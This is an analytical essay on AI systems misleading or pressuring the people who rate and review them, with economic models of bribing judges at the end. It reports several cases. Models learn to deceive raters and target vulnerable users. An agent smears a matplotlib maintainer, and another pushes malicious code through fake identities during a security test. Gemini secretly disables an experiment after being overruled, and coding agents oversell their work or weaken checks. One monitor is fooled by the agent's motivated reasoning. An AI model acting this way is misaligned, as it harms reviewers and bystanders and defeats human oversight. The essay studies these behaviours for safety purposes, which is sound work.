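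The original team replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check long documents. This has some merit, but the paper never mentioned it, and the setup doesn't match a real rater's situation very closely, since someone with three minutes and the passage in front of them can at least look up a quotation.

The criticism makes the reading task poor evidence about what ordinary RLHF does. It doesn't challenge the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained model, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study. The programming result also looks more reliable. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a cap on program length may have encouraged dense code, but nobody has shown that the effect disappears when those faults are fixed. RLHF can apparently teach a model to mislead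 raters when the reward doesn't account for whatever would expose the mistake. Experiments on models with seven or eight billion parameters, small even in 2024, can't show how often that happens in commercial training.

### Singling out vulnerable users

Chatbot companies can also train on feedback from their own users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This feedback is free to collect, but the companies have little control over who gives it or why. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied where this could lead by training a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the answers.

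The four settings were therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky choices and political questions. At first, every simulated user was willing to reward bad behaviour. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and agreeing with political opinions, however extreme. In the travel setting, the booking software always failed and users reacted badly when told, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

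Most real people would not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users vulnerable in this way and the rest preferring sound advice. Each conversation included background describing the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to tell the two groups apart, encouraging harmful behaviour in the vulnerable 2% and behaving properly with nearly everyone else. The result held when the background contained other clues instead of the word "gullible".

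This sort of targeting is hard to spot. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of seeing no vulnerable user. Standard tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, didn't reveal it either, because the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as it had before training.

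The remedies were disappointing too. Mixing in safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Having another model screen out bad conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the trained model began talking users out of their trips, such as by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

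The researchers decided in advance how vulnerable users would respond, so the experiment doesn't show how many such people exist, only that a model can learn through training to find them if they do. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to single out, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. That protection weakens when raters chat with the model themselves and reveal something about who they are.

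### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. User ratings had helped to shape the update, which flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. The company believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term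 feedback.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tried it on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. This was a poor test for sycophancy, because users can like a model that tries too hard to please them, and the release process had no specific test for the problem. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, although they were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' response and later admitted that this was a mistake.

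Unlike the simulations, the episode involved a real product and real users. But it is weaker evidence about causes, because several things changed at once and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings. The company called its explanation an early assessment.

### How persuadable people are

In several studies from 2026, researchers tell a capable model to persuade people and measure how well it succeeds, instead of training a model on approval to see what it learns. These studies can't show that training produces deception, but they give a rough idea of how much a model could gain by learning it.

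*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest contest, with almost 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told which they had been talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

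Another eight hours of coaching, in which debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, narrowed the gap but did not close it. The AI normally replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across the various groups of persuaders, those who made more claims changed more minds.

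Whether the claims were true didn't seem to matter much. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05). This is probably the most worrying result for anyone who relies on raters, because it suggests that a long, dense answer can persuade people with claims they have no time to check.

In another of the team's experiments, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. So the AI could change how people used their money as well as what they said they believed.

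Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) also found that the truth gives an AI less of an advantage than one might hope. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, they had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative. But a later correction reversed the increase in belief, and instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

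Raters often have to decide whether an answer is correct, which is quite different from forming a political opinion or judging a conspiracy theory. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a rater's work, with questions on physics, probability and logic. Participants answered first, then discussed some of the questions with an AI for up to five minutes and could change their answers. Some had an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer. Those who saw the right answer after each conversation learned to be wary and went along with the assistant only 21% of the time. Those who didn't went along with it 48% of the time, no less often than people with a consistently truthful assistant (38%).

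Raters seldom find out whether they were right, so their situation resembles the version without feedback. Even participants who got feedback, and noticed that the assistant was often wrong, couldn't tell whether it was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. Of the tactics studied, flattery was most strongly associated with success.

Knowing that the other party is an AI may not help either. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) told some participants that they were chatting with an AI and others that they were chatting with a person, though a language model wrote the replies in both cases. Tomaino reports that those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in arguing with something they didn't expect to persuade. The topics were matters of taste, such as the best time of day to exercise,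 so the finding may not apply to a rater whose job is to find fault.

### Covert arguments and open ones

In everyday use, AI persuasion can be much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The others behaved normally, but some of their users had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

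The researchers conclude that survey experiments, in which people have to sit through the argument, probably overstate the danger to democracy. A chatbot can't force its users to debate economic policy. This is much less reassuring about judges than about voters, because a rater or code reviewer has to read what the model wrote, which is closer to the open conversation. The result may be somewhat reassuring about slower tactics, such as an agent dropping hints to a maintainer over months of routine contact. But part of the difference could simply reflect less exposure, since the covert chatbot argued only when the topic came up.

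Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The drop would matter a lot in an election campaign, but a rater gives a verdict within minutes of reading the answer, when the effect is strongest.

Neither experiment tested a trained judge who had the evidence and enough time to check it. Both measured opinions on policy, which can't be marked right or wrong, and the participants had no professional duty to get anything right. A model evaluator can rerun a test, look up a claim, ask a colleague, or return to the report the next morning. The freelancers and students in Wen and colleagues' study had practice and evidence, but only three or ten minutes.

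Limited evidence suggests that better conditions would help. Feedback made a large difference in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, and participants who enjoy thinking hard resisted persuasion best. In the policy debates, the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew the issue well (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). None of this shows how experienced reviewers would handle a model that had learned to get wrong answers past them. A good test would give some of these reviewers ten minutes and others a full day.

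## AI agents that pressure the people reviewing their work

In 2026, two agents with internet access went beyond misleading answers and put pressure on people who review open-source code.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, which has about 130 million downloads a month. By early 2026, people using coding agents were sending the project so many poor contributions that its maintainers required any new code to have a human who could show that they understood it. In February, Shambaugh closed a request to contribute code from an account called MJ Rathbun, which was routine under the rule. An agent ran the account with OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act by itself from someone's computer.

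The agent replied with a blog post of about 1,100 words, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". As Shambaugh describes it, the agent had gone through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, and had searched the internet for personal information about him. The post called his decision to close the request prejudice and claimed that he had acted out of insecurity, because a machine that could optimize code made him question his own purpose. The agent also made up some details and presented them as fact. A second post listed lessons from the episode, including that a contributor's public record is useful for exposing hypocrisy.

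Most of the post was about Shambaugh's character, and putting his reputation at stake made it harder for him to refuse the patch. Arguing that the patch was worth having would have been honest persuasion.

The attack didn't change Shambaugh's decision. The agent later published an apology, but it left the attack online and kept sending code to other projects. In his third post, Shambaugh attributes the outcome partly to luck. He already knew that the author was an AI agent, so he didn't have to worry that an obsessive human might want to hurt him. He had also removed much of his personal information from the internet, and he had hours free that day to write his own account. He doubts that the next thousand targets will be as well prepared. The technology site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article with quotes that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. The site admitted this,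 and the reporter apologized.

### Who was responsible

The agent's operator eventually came forward in an anonymous statement, reproduced in Shambaugh's fourth post. The operator said they had set up the agent as a social experiment, to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. Their messages to it were mostly five to ten words long. When it reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said their only reaction to the complaints was to tell the agent to act more professionally. They had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. They never explained why they left it running for six days after the attack.

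The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get a model past its safety training. It isn't clear who wrote the combative lines, because OpenClaw's default settings invite an agent to revise this file and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared.

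Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. The account was active for 59 hours without a break, and the attack appeared eight hours in. The account published two posts of around 1,000 words back to back, faster than a person could have researched them.

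This is good evidence against a human impostor, but much weaker evidence against an operator who typed one angry sentence and left the agent to do the rest. The public record covers only what the agent did on GitHub, and the private messages are known only from the operator, who has an obvious reason to play down their own part. In a later interview, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh accepted that someone could have steered the agent part of the time, but he still thought the operator's hands-off account was more likely than not.

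He also argues that the answer matters less than people think, since an operator who can order a personal attack with a few words is also a problem. That seems right for the maintainer, but the answer matters more to anyone choosing a remedy, because retraining a model does not restrain its operator.

### A security test that reached a real project

In the second case, nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, and its transcripts survive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. An agent in such a test might have to retrieve protected data. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs.

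In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the open internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run in 35. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by one agent.

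That agent first tried the permitted routes and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then chose a public open-source project as a way in, without properly checking whether the project had any connection to the test. The project was unrelated, and its maintainer was a real developer. The agent submitted a change containing malicious code, looked up the people who ran the project, and used several invented identities to press for approval. When several people say a change is useful, a maintainer has some reason to believe them, but here the agent had invented them all.

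An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. The agent called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to fix it, and tried to put the malicious code back. It also considered starting again under a new identity.

The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. The agent kept trying until it reached the limit on how much text it could use. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour it had ended every run. The institute found no resulting harm, but admitted that the margin was narrow in several cases because human vigilance, not a technical barrier, had prevented it. The detailed accounts come from AISI and Anthropic, which both had the transcripts. These accounts record the maintainer's refusal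 but not what the exchange was like for the maintainer.

#### The conditions of the test

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. Customers do not get Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought models with safety training needed that instruction.

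Some of the tasks were also faulty because their instructions prohibited access to a network the agent needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. A nearly impossible task probably makes a model more likely to break rules, but AISI found unsanctioned behaviour even in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

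Under these conditions, responsibility is shared. The programmer Simon Willison attributed the attack to AISI itself, writing that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed a lack of monitoring for this incident and for similar ones at AI companies. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn called the experiment reasonable practice but agreed that monitoring designed for the test should have been running from the start. AISI's general security system caught the problem only after the agent had spent time trying to influence real people.

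AISI has since changed how it runs such tests. Staff now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and AISI is building finer controls over what an agent can reach. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. By early August it had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. METR, an independent evaluation group, is to review the incident.

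### Did the agent think the maintainer was fictional?

During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". If it sincerely believed they were characters in the exercise, its conduct looks less alarming, since lying to a simulated character harms nobody. AISI could not tell at first whether the agent believed this, and in October published a set of replays designed to find out.

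In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had the model continue a run from an edited summary. Software routinely replaces the record of a long task with a summary when the record grows too long for a model to handle. The researchers produced a summary for the moment just before the agent submitted the malicious code, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet connection was real. The model continued for up to 50 turns, while another program made up the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the outside world. The researchers also asked the model separately whether attacking was within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

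After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. Adding a further section that explicitly ordered it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

Telling the agent that the maintainer was real did not change its conduct much, so maintainers are unlikely to stop such an agent by explaining that they are human. Directly prohibiting the conduct worked far better than giving the agent the facts that would justify the prohibition.

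The reasons the model gave were also one-sided. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same instructions. Mythos 5 made these errors more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning", which probably favours whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task. They couldn't see details of its training, so the evidence for that cause is indirect.

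A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may accept the agent's excuse for its actions. Anthropic concluded that its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident at the company, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

The replays don't settle what happened inside the original run. They were simulations themselves, and a model might have noticed. A model's answers to questions may also have little to do with what drives it during a task. But the objection is mostly about blame. A maintainer who hears from a string of invented supporters is under the same pressure whatever the model believes about them.

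### Newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues ran the replays on seven models. Six frequently continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The researchers also built a broader test of 100 simulated security challenges, each with a clear target and an unrelated outsider that the model might attack. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason its reasoning gave when it did not.

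| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
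| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These are rates of attempted attacks, and not every attack involved pressure on a human reviewer. The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but mainly because it did not find a way to, so a more capable model with the same disposition could have a much higher rate. GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 also did far better here than in the replays, which began with the malicious change ready to submit and in which both models often went ahead. Models may be more likely to avoid starting such a plan than to abandon one already under way.

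Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 clearly behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed. AISI is less sure, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. If a model behaves well when it suspects a test, a low score may mean only that the test was easy to recognize.

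Suspicion can also make a model behave worse in a test than it would in a real setting. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that the responses it got were fake, and it tried to deliver malicious code in about a third of them. It might have been more careful if it had thought the outsiders were real. The replays of Mythos 5 give some reason to doubt this, but they concerned a different model. AISI advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has said it thinks the setting is simulated. That seems sensible after an incident in which a model said this about a real setting.

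### Staged experiments

Before either case, the best-known evidence that an AI agent might threaten someone came from experiments Anthropic published in 2025. In these fictional scenarios, models facing shutdown sometimes resorted to blackmail, such as threatening to reveal an extramarital affair. The victim had a say in whether the system would keep running, which gave it a similar reason to apply pressure even though the victim wasn't reviewing its work. Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely, as Shambaugh noted when he became the target of a milder version.

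Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests by the time *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up with four new kinds of failure. In these scenarios, agents secretly altered research, helped a user commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next, and coached people to disclose confidential information.

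The research scenario comes closest to a case of an agent misleading a reviewer. A project leader at an AI company has overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that open resistance would fail because her team would restart the job. It secretly disabled the part of the experiment it objected to, then reported a successful run. The project leader learned the truth only because she asked specific questions before release, including whether the summary left out any changes. The agent could no longer hide the change by omission, and it admitted what it had done.

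Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hid an unauthorized action once in 20 runs, and the ten other models never did so in 200 runs combined. Open interference was much more common. Most models sometimes stopped or changed the experiment without permission but told the team.

Lynch and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a ranking. They were looking for failures and kept adjusting the scenario while testing it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model may have a clean record only because nobody searched as hard for a version of the scenario in which it would fail. The samples are also small. A model that hid nothing in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 16%, using the usual 95% interval. Gemini 3.1 Pro said it suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs, but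 it hid its interference about as often when it voiced no suspicion (4 of 8 runs) as when it did (7 of 12).

The objection that such scenarios are contrived is therefore fair when they are used to estimate how often agents behave this way. Someone who searches long enough for a failure will probably find one, and how often it recurs in the chosen scenario is little guide to how often it happens in ordinary use. The objection is weaker against the claim that agents can behave this way at all. Nobody designed the matplotlib case to produce an attack. AISI's test was artificial, but its staff were measuring hacking ability and did not expect the agent to turn to a stranger's project.

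#### Which kind of pressure works

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how well different kinds of pressure work when one AI agent reviews another's request. The first agent sought approval for something that deserved rejection, such as code with a security flaw, a plan that broke a privacy policy, or a report that didn't follow its stated method. The second agent checked the request against written rules and gave a verdict. The researchers told the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs in which it only submitted the request.

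Across the three settings, telling the agent to deceive raised approval by 31 percentage points, telling it to persuade by 19, and telling it to coerce by 6. Some of the increase came from persistence. An agent told to influence the reviewer could keep arguing after a refusal and send up to four messages in all, while ordinary runs ended with the first verdict.

The agents did not stick to their assigned methods. Those told to persuade were forbidden to make things up, but 57% of their conversations contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% in the ordinary runs. Coercion had little effect partly because some models refused to try it, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused in 95% of its runs. In runs where an agent attempted coercion and otherwise followed its instructions, approval rose by 15 points, though the researchers think this overstates the effect.

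The threats may not have caused the approvals. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 threatened the reviewer in every coercion run and won approval in 13% and 12% of them, respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made a threat but won approval in 18%. When reviewers refused after a threat, they called the threat coercion 80% of the time and usually added that it had not affected their decision. When they approved after a threat, they never gave it as their reason.

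Threats might affect human reviewers more than they affected the AI reviewers. An AI reviewer has no career, family or home address, and some of the threats concerned harm to a named person in the scenario, not to the reviewer. The finding about deception seems more likely to apply to human reviewers, because the deception relied on claims that the reviewer could not check. In code review, for instance, agents won approvals by describing how the software would run after release, which the reviewer could not verify and sometimes repeated as fact. The persuasion studies on human participants also give little reason to expect people to notice false claims.

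The researchers ordered the agents to apply pressure, so the experiment tests whether agents can and will do so when told to, not how often they would do it unprompted. The researchers also gave the agents convenient tools for punishing the reviewer. Smith and colleagues don't consider that realistic where the stakes are high, and a sensible company would not let an agent penalize its own supervisor.

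### Ordinary coding sessions

Records of everyday work are a better guide than staged scenarios to how often AI agents misbehave unprompted. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for Transluce, a research group that studies AI behaviour. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own staff. A language model checked each transcript against detailed rules for two kinds of behaviour. *Overselling* means giving a false or misleading picture of how well the work has gone. *Monitor evasion* means weakening checks or reviews without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences.

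In the public collection, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling and 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion, or roughly 90 sessions each. Some of the agents in these cases falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. The totals also include other behaviours, so severe cases of such claims must occur in fewer than 4% of sessions, and probably far fewer. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were only 0.1% for severe overselling and 0.0% for severe monitor evasion. A single rate for "coding agents" would therefore be misleading, since so much seems to depend on who is using them and for what. The figures also can't be used to rank models, because each model worked on different tasks.

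Most of this behavior is much milder than inventing identities or attacking someone publicly. In one session, an agent that had to update a set of tests deleted one that kept failing, then reported the job as done with a green tick. A small deception like this can succeed without planning or contact with strangers if the user trusts the summary and doesn't check the files.

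## What it costs to bribe or threaten a judge

Unlike a deceived judge, one who takes a bribe or gives in to a threat knows that the verdict is wrong, so the other side has to make it worth giving. As a simplification, the judge gives way when

b + t > m + qF

The bribe is b, and the harm the judge expects for refusing is t. The judge's personal reluctance is m, the smallest payment that would overcome it if there were no risk. The chance of being caught and punished is q, and the penalty is F.

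Suppose m is 20, q is 0.1 and F is 500. The right-hand side is then 20 + 50 = 70, so the bribe must exceed 70. If the judge also believes a threat worth 60, any bribe above 10 is enough. Doubling the penalty to 1,000 raises the right-hand side to 120.

| Penalty | Bribe needed without a threat | Bribe needed with a threat worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | more than 70 | more than 10 |
| 1,000 | more than 120 | more than 60 |

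The larger penalty raises the bribe by 50 points in both columns, but a threat worth 110 would bring the bribe back down to 10. Doubling the chance of detection to 0.2 would have the same effect as doubling the penalty.

Real people don't add up guilt, money and fear on a single scale, and some would refuse any bribe, however large. The inequality also leaves out that the judge could report the approach to the police. It does account for doubt about a threat, since a harm of 120 counts as 60 if the judge thinks it has an even chance of happening.

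### Paying judges well

One way to raise F is to make the job worth keeping. The economists Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying enforcers such as police officers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would have more to lose. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, gives the argument in its simplest form, which ignores personal reluctance. An honest enforcer earns the wage w. One who takes a bribe earns w + b if nobody notices, and otherwise loses both the job and the bribe and earns the outside wage, v. The two choices are equally attractive when

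w = qv + (1 − q)(w + b), or w − v = b(1 − q)/q

To deter a judge from taking a bribe of 70 when the chance of detection is 10%, the job has to pay 630 more than the alternative. At a 50% chance the extra pay falls to 70, and at 1% it rises to 6,930. If there is no chance of detection, no salary is high enough.

Becker and Stigler suggested recovering the extra pay by charging people a fee when they start the job. In theory, an employer could then raise the salary and the fee together and save money by checking very rarely. But an employer who has already collected the fee would be tempted to dismiss people without cause. Similarly, anyone who has a stake in the verdict and controls the judge's job can threaten to take away the 630 that makes a bribe unattractive.

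Evidence from Buenos Aires fits the idea that pay works only in combination with monitoring. Olken describes a study by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky of what the city's public hospitals paid for identical supplies during a crackdown on corruption. Prices fell by 14.6% in the first nine months, when monitoring was most intense, then rose to 9.7% below their original level as monitoring eased. In this second phase, hospitals that paid their purchasing officers relatively well got lower prices, but the researchers found no clear effect of pay in the first phase. Perhaps monitoring was strict enough at first to deter badly paid officers too, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out some effect of pay.

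Inspection also doesn't always lead to punishment. In an experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100%, and the share of spending that went missing fell from about 28% to 19%. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but mostly careless procedure and missing receipts, which don't prove theft. So q has to be the chance of a penalty, which can be low even when someone checks every case. The audits also led projects to hire more relatives of village officials and project heads, something the auditors didn't check. Olken's evidence suggests this was another way of taking money, though hiring relatives can have innocent reasons.

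Detection may also depend on a judge's colleagues, because if they are all corrupt, nobody is likely to report anything. Olken gives an example in which the chance of detection equals the share of officials who are honest. When the extra pay equals the bribe, honesty is the better choice only if more than half of the officials are honest. A short crackdown could therefore have a lasting effect if it makes most of the group honest.

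### Combining bribes with threats

Colombian drug cartels used to offer judges "plata o plomo" (silver or lead), meaning a bribe or a bullet. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models this kind of offer. The punishments in the model include lawsuits and smear campaigns as well as violence, so it also covers nonviolent groups.

A pressure group wants a favour from an official and makes a single offer, with no bargaining. It promises a bribe for agreeing and a punishment for refusing, and the official believes both. If c stands for everything that makes the official reluctant (m + qF in the inequality above), the official accepts when b is at least c − t. A fraction γ of officials are able to accept. The rest can't, because they are incorruptible or because someone is watching them, and the group doesn't know which kind it is facing. If the favour is worth π, the group's expected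 profit is

γ × (π − cost of the bribe) − (1 − γ) × cost of carrying out the threat

A group that offers officials a bribe and threatens to punish them if they refuse spends money on the bribe only when an official accepts, and on the punishment only when an official refuses. If 90 out of 100 officials accept, the group pays 90 bribes and punishes 10 people.

Dal Bó and colleagues assume that the first small bribe or threat costs almost nothing and that each further increase costs more than the last. The group then always uses some of both, and together they add up to exactly c. If both costs rise with the square of the amount and are otherwise equal, the best threat is γ × c. With invented values of 0.9 for γ and 70 for c, the group threatens harm worth 63 and offers a bribe of only 7. Adding threats also makes smaller favours worth pursuing. In this example, the group will act for a favour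 worth a tenth of what it would need if it could only bribe.

An official who takes the bribe gains 7 points but bears the 70 points of guilt and risk, and so ends up 63 worse off, the same as an official who refuses. This loss affects who takes the job, which is the model's most original result. People in the model apply for public office only if it pays at least as much as they could earn elsewhere, and recruiters pick the ablest applicant. Threats make the job less attractive, so the ablest people stay away. Bribes alone don't have this effect, because nobody has to take one.

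A heavier penalty for corruption can lead to fewer attempts but make the remaining ones involve harsher threats. If doubling the penalty raises c from 70 to 120, the group in the example raises its threat from 63 to 108 and its bribe from 7 to 12. There are fewer attempts because the smallest favour worth pursuing becomes nearly three times as large. How much the threat grows depends on the assumption that large bribes are disproportionately hard to deliver. If each extra unit of bribe cost the same as the last, the group could offset the higher penalty entirely with a larger bribe.

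Dal Bó and colleagues use a case from 2002 to show how little violence a threat can require when people believe it. The Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded that 463 mayors resign and threatened them with kidnapping and murder. Within two months it had killed two mayors, and 222 had resigned. When Colombian court employees went on strike in 1989, they asked for bulletproof vests and armoured cars instead of higher pay.

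#### Why anyone believes a threat

*Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) shows why a group that deals with many officials in turn might punish one who refuses, even though the punishment takes effort and doesn't change that official's decision. The officials can't tell whether the group always punishes or would prefer not to. If it lets one refusal go, later officials learn that its threats are empty and demand larger bribes.

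In one of their examples, the group meets ten officials, each with a reluctance of 3, and can inflict harm worth 1.3 at a cost of 1 to itself. In the early meetings it would punish any refusal, so officials accept a bribe of 1.7 (3 minus 1.3). Towards the end the group has less future business to protect, so the threat becomes less certain and the bribe goes up. A bettor who needs one favourable report has less reason to carry out a threat than a company whose products will face the same evaluators every year.

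Threats also depend less on reputation when the punishment is easy to carry out. The AI agent's attack on Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, took its operator little or no effort. In the model of Dal Bó and colleagues, making threats easier to carry out leads to stronger threats, smaller bribes, more frequent corruption and less able officials. The prediction about ability could matter a lot in open-source software, where maintainers are often volunteers who can leave at any time, but one attack that didn't change the verdict is too little evidence to test it.

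#### Protection from lawsuits

Legal immunity stops groups from threatening officials with false accusations in court, but it also protects officials who are corrupt. In the model, immunity reduces corruption where courts are bad at separating true accusations from false ones, because it then mainly protects honest officials. It increases corruption where courts are good at this, but it may still attract abler people to the job, so a country with good courts can face a choice between more capable officials and more honest ones.

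### Higher pay and criminal attacks in Italy

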